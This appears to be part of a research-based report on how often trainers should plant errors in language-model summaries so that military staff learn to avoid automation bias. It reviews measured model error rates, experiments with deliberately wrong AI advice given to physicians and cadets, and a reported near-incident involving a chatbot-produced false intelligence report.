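*What's Going On With Me* examined letters that GPT-4, a now dated model, wrote for patients. It found medical errors in 31 of 860 sentences (3.6%), ranging from 2.5% to 4.5% by topic. If each sentence in a 20-sentence summary has a 3.6% chance of being wrong, 52% of summaries will contain at least one error. To keep that share to 2%, the model could make an error in only about one sentence in 1,000. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that 96% of a model's sentences are correct when half its summaries contain an error. If errors cluster in a few summaries,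 the share affected will be lower than calculated here.

The rate also depends on how serious an error has to be before it counts. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement to staff planning. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the first step of military planning, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Each model read packets of ten to twelve invented documents, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and wrote a brief on each packet. Another model graded the briefs against pass/fail requirements that experts had written and ranked by importance.

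The best model met 62% of the 1,257 requirements, which were spread over ten scenarios, so its average brief missed nearly 50. If a brief counts as wrong when it misses any requirement, the model's error rate would probably be 100%. Counting only failures that could change a decision would give a lower rate, but people would disagree about which failures those are. Four qualified planners who graded briefs had an agreement score of only 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

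Writing a brief from a dozen conflicting documents is much harder than summarising one report, so this result does not make a 2% error rate implausible for summaries. But an officer who has learned to expect 2% from summaries should not assume the same rate for a plan from the same model.

### Differences between models and between months

In a test of seven chatbots before the US elections of November 2026, 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test reported comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since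 improved Copilot's answers. Planting errors at the average rate of 14% in training would have made Claude seem more reliable than it was and ChatGPT less reliable. Copilot's own rate might have been out of date within weeks.

A language model's error rate depends as much on the task as on the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave several models two sets of dermatology questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of the multiple-choice questions, but only 77% of the open-ended questions about cases published after its training. Gemma 3, a weaker model, fell from 77% to 38%. The two sets differed in both format and the novelty of the cases, so either could explain the drop. GPT-5 led Gemma 3 by 16 points on the multiple-choice questions and by about 40 on the newer cases, so a headquarters that compared them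 only on multiple-choice scores would have underestimated the gap on the newer cases.

The safest course is for a headquarters to measure its model's error rate on its own reports. Suppose it checks 500 summaries and finds ten serious errors. The observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%. At five minutes per summary, the audit takes nearly 42 hours, and staff have to repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

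The auditors will also miss some errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged a model's answers to scholarly questions. Only one to three of them mentioned specific types of hallucination (plausible invented content) without prompting, and one noticed a false citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. The experts identified more when given a list of error types. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of non-existent citations in academic work, expects similar errors to be more common and harder to detect in government reports, which lack the checking tools available for scholarly citations.

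Using a language model as the auditor would save time, but the model can miss most errors and invent others. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a model to find them. It found 50% of the errors in single documents but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported absurdities that were not in any document. Staff who relied on such an audit could easily conclude that their model hardly ever errs, or waste hours looking for errors that do not exist.

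### Experiments with planted errors in a model's advice

Several recent experiments planted errors in advice from language models, all at rates far above 2%. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

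Akhtar and colleagues (2025) preregistered the trial in *Trust or Verify?* as single-blind, so the physicians presumably did not know that any advice had been altered. About 70% of them chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But we cannot tell from the average whether some physicians also became suspicious and rejected sound advice on the other cases.

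Physicians in the trial were vulnerable to wrong advice even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT model. For every physician, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from the judgements of three other models. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

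Everyone in that trial received advice that was wrong 50% of the time, so a benchmark figure would have been a poor guide to that advice unless it was also around 50%. The ratings of individual recommendations therefore seem more likely to explain the improvement, but the trial tested the two together and cannot separate their effects.

Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors in Biro's study, which injected errors into 22% of the drafts, sent at least one faulty reply. According to epocrates, four in five said the drafts reduced their mental workload, which may be why so few caught all the errors.

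Only Jones and colleagues compared several error rates in a language model's advice. Their students had no special training, but the instructions warned them that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically. The consent form also disclosed that the study involved some deception. With feedback, students adopted the answers of a model with a perfect record 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a bad record gave the model no disadvantage. These percentages depend on how sure students were of their first answers. The percentages were higher in the experiment described earlier, which ended with a question that students felt unsure about.

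So a general warning did not protect students who got no feedback. That study used rates of 0%, 50% and 100%, so it doesn't help in choosing between 5% and 20%. None of these experiments trained people at different rates and then tested them with a model that was nearly always right.

### What is known about military users

The best-known study of automation bias in national security did not use military participants. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little more tended to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most background, according to the later published version.

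If the same people move along that curve as they learn, a short introduction to AI could turn mild distrust into over-reliance. That would matter for courses like the one Hauck describes, where most students were new to using AI in operations. But the study compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course. Even its most knowledgeable participants may have known little about AI, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

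*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. When the AI's advice was wrong on an easier aircraft, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%), but this information made almost no difference to the public.

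This suggests that future officers pay attention to what they hear about an aid's reliability, so they may well take note if a trainer states the model's own error rate. The cadets' training is only one possible reason for their better results. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, which is close to guessing between two options. The analysis allowed for practice scores, but the samples may have differed in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. The experiment also didn't test missing warnings or involve reading text, so it is weak evidence of how cadets would check a summary.

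Cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did, so a course that only made them more suspicious would address their smaller problem, accepting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding, under extreme stress, their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the opposite danger, automation bias. One of its three case studies is on air defence in the US Army and Navy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend reducing the bias through the design of systems and the processes around them, not just through training.

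By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias but sets no error rate for that training. According to *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the main US directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to systems that analyse intelligence or rank courses of action. A trainer planning an exercise that uses AI summaries therefore has little official guidance on how often the model should fail.

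### Current use and a false alarm at sea

US military staff now use language models on a large scale. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes its growth over six months. Most of the work is administrative, such as drafting job descriptions and summarising meeting notes. One official said that reports to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time now take five, because staff load the source documents and have the AI write the draft. Even 20 hours spent checking a draft against its sources would be worthwhile, but people used to five hours may not see it that way.

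Many of these users are new to the technology. Soon after the launch, DefenseScoop reported that troops and civilian staff who might never have used such models were being told to use them daily. The War Department offers free training designed to build confidence in using AI, and says that connecting the model to Google Search dramatically reduces hallucinations. A web search may well help with public facts, but staff cannot use it to check a summary against last night's patrol report. Public accounts of exercises that deliberately stage a language model's failure are hard to find. The Marine-themed handouts described earlier come close, but they are classroom worksheets.

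Language models are also used in intelligence work, where they have contributed to at least one near disaster. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces began planning a response. The report was false, and its author had used AI, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), drawing on the same CNN investigation, adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Commanders stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air and armed troops were preparing to board, according to PCWPlus' *Kevésen múlott, hogy az AI hallucinációja háborúhoz vezessen*,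 a Hungarian account of CNN's story.

The story relies on four unnamed sources, and one failure can't be used to estimate the error rate, because nobody has published how many other manifests analysts gave to chatbots. But the failure is an example of a serious error. The chatbot drew a false warning from a real document, and people are reluctant to ignore warnings. A course whose planted errors were all missing warnings would not prepare an analyst for a false one.

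### The case for a high rate

The best argument for planting many errors is that peacetime tests may greatly understate a model's error rate in war. An enemy will send false signals, units will lose contact halfway through a report, and events will look unlike anything in the test set. Officers trained at a realistic peacetime rate would then be complacent in war, when mistakes are most dangerous.

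*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, gives this argument some support. When 40% of the intelligence was contradictory, the decision score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one line of reporting arbitrarily and ignore whatever contradicted it. When information on terrain and nearby civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, they often reduced the problem to comparing those numbers.

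The score's shortfall from a perfect 1 roughly tripled, from 0.16 to 0.52. If the officer's error rate grew in the same proportion, it would rise from 2% to 6.5%, still well below 20%. But a decision score is not an error rate, Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and a clever enemy could do more damage than a benchmark does. So a wartime rate of 20% is possible, though nobody has shown it.

One of the two mistakes also wastes far more time than the other. Suppose the model gets 2% of summaries wrong in ordinary conditions and 20% in bad ones. With the 10-minute checks and 300-minute errors used earlier, checking 100 summaries wastes 460 minutes in ordinary conditions but saves 4,400 in bad ones. Checking every summary is therefore better than checking none if bad conditions affect more than about one in ten. A trainer who expects a war might reasonably accept some wasted effort in peacetime.

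### Why one high rate for everything is a poor answer

Injecting errors at a uniform rate of 20% teaches officers to be suspicious all the time, but they need to recognise which conditions justify suspicion. The table compares four ways of choosing which of 1,000 summaries to check, when 100 of them come from bad conditions.

| What the officer checks | Summaries checked | Errors caught, out of 38 | Minutes saved overall |
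|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 34 | 260 |
| Summaries from bad conditions, always recognising them | 100 | 18 | 4,400 |
| The same, but missing 20% of them and wrongly including 10% of ordinary summaries | 170 | 16 | 3,100 |

Even an officer who often misjudges the conditions saves far more time than one who checks everything. Checking everything catches twice as many errors, and would be the better policy if each missed error lost 3,000 minutes. But it takes 167 hours, which a headquarters in the middle of a battle is unlikely to have.

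The experiments on training also favour teaching people the conditions in which a model tends to fail. More phishing emails in training did not make people more discerning, and neither did a model's bad record in Jones and colleagues' study. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle false answers from AI. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence limited. Some of the air traffic experiments described earlier also suggest that such descriptions help.

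Checking summaries against their source reports more often does not protect against some kinds of deception either. If the enemy plants a false report and the model summarises it accurately, the officer who compares the two will find that they match. The officer can detect the lie only by comparing the report with others. Training for deception therefore has to include this comparison, which officers would not learn from single-report summaries, however many errors were injected into them.

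A good objection to relying on known conditions is that war produces conditions nobody has listed. An officer who has learned to distrust summaries of conflicting reports may relax when the reports agree, and the model may then fail for a new reason. Random checks offer some protection because they don't depend on anyone recognising the danger. Suppose the staff check 20 summaries at random each day, catch 90% of the errors in them, and check everything if they find two or more. They would check everything on 90% of days if the error rate were 20%, but on only 5% of days if it were 2%. The random checks take three hours and 20 minutes a day, which the staff can share, and they keep measuring the error rate as conditions change.

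### Errors that read well

When an alarm fails to sound, nothing on the screen is false, and the gauges still show the fault. A language model's error usually appears among true statements. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that model output can be partly correct and that models state invented content as fluently as fact. An officer who checks the first three claims in a summary and finds them right may reasonably trust the fourth, even though it is wrong.

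It is less certain that fluency makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the advice contained no prose. Radiologists saw a category for each mammogram that supposedly came from a new AI product. The category was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the category was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. People can evidently follow bad advice even without fluent prose. Fluency may matter more because it removes clues that would help a reader find the error.

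Trainers should avoid planting errors that stand out. The model in Parekh and colleagues' test found 75% of absurd insertions but only half of the reversed meanings. People may differ from models in this, but an officer will probably also spot a nonsensical sentence more easily than a bridge whose reported status has been changed from closed to open.

A realistic error should also come with a source. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 physicians answered questions, saw a model's answers with citations, judged whether the citations supported them, and could then change their own answers. About one in eight of the model's answers was wrong, and none of the errors were planted. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers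 did not assign the citations at random. Still, an officer might well accept a false claim about a bridge because it cites a real report that discusses the bridge. Trainers should plant some errors of this kind, so that officers practise reading what a source says as well as confirming that it exists.

The list of error types that helped the experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* would also be useful in class. It might include invented facts, reversed meanings, missing warnings, and conclusions that go beyond the source, like the one about the ship. Trainers should take the list away when they test routine performance.

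If officers can question the model at work, they need to practise doing so. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a model were substantially more persuasive than a fixed message that only stated the answer, and officers don't face that persuasion when they check a printed page for planted errors. In a live chat, however, the model may correct a planted error as soon as the officer asks about it, which makes the exercise too easy. Trainers could instruct the model to defend the false claim, but if it defended every one, officers might come to treat a quick retraction as proof of honesty. It would be more realistic to copy how the model responds when someone questions errors it made itself.

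### Planting bad conditions

Trainers can avoid inventing many of these errors by changing the reports that go into the model. They could take the records of an old exercise, add reports that contradict each other, delete parts of others, and run the headquarters' current model on the result. The model's errors would then be real, and trainers could count them to estimate its error rate under those conditions.

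A course could use 20 summaries of conflicting or incomplete reports and 80 of routine ones. Suppose the model got four of the 20 wrong, and trainers chose the routine batch to include two errors. An officer who learns in the ideal way described earlier, and counts the two groups separately, will expect errors in 22.7% of summaries based on conflicting or incomplete reports and 3.7% of routine ones. An officer who combines the groups will expect 6.9% everywhere. To keep officers from combining them, trainers should say which group each summary came from when they give feedback. The officer sees six errors in the course, compared with 20 if trainers planted errors in a fifth of all 100 summaries.

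If the model made no errors on the damaged reports, trainers could add contradictions to the reports until it did, or plant a few errors of the kinds it had made elsewhere. They should then tell officers that the conditions were extreme or that the errors were planted.
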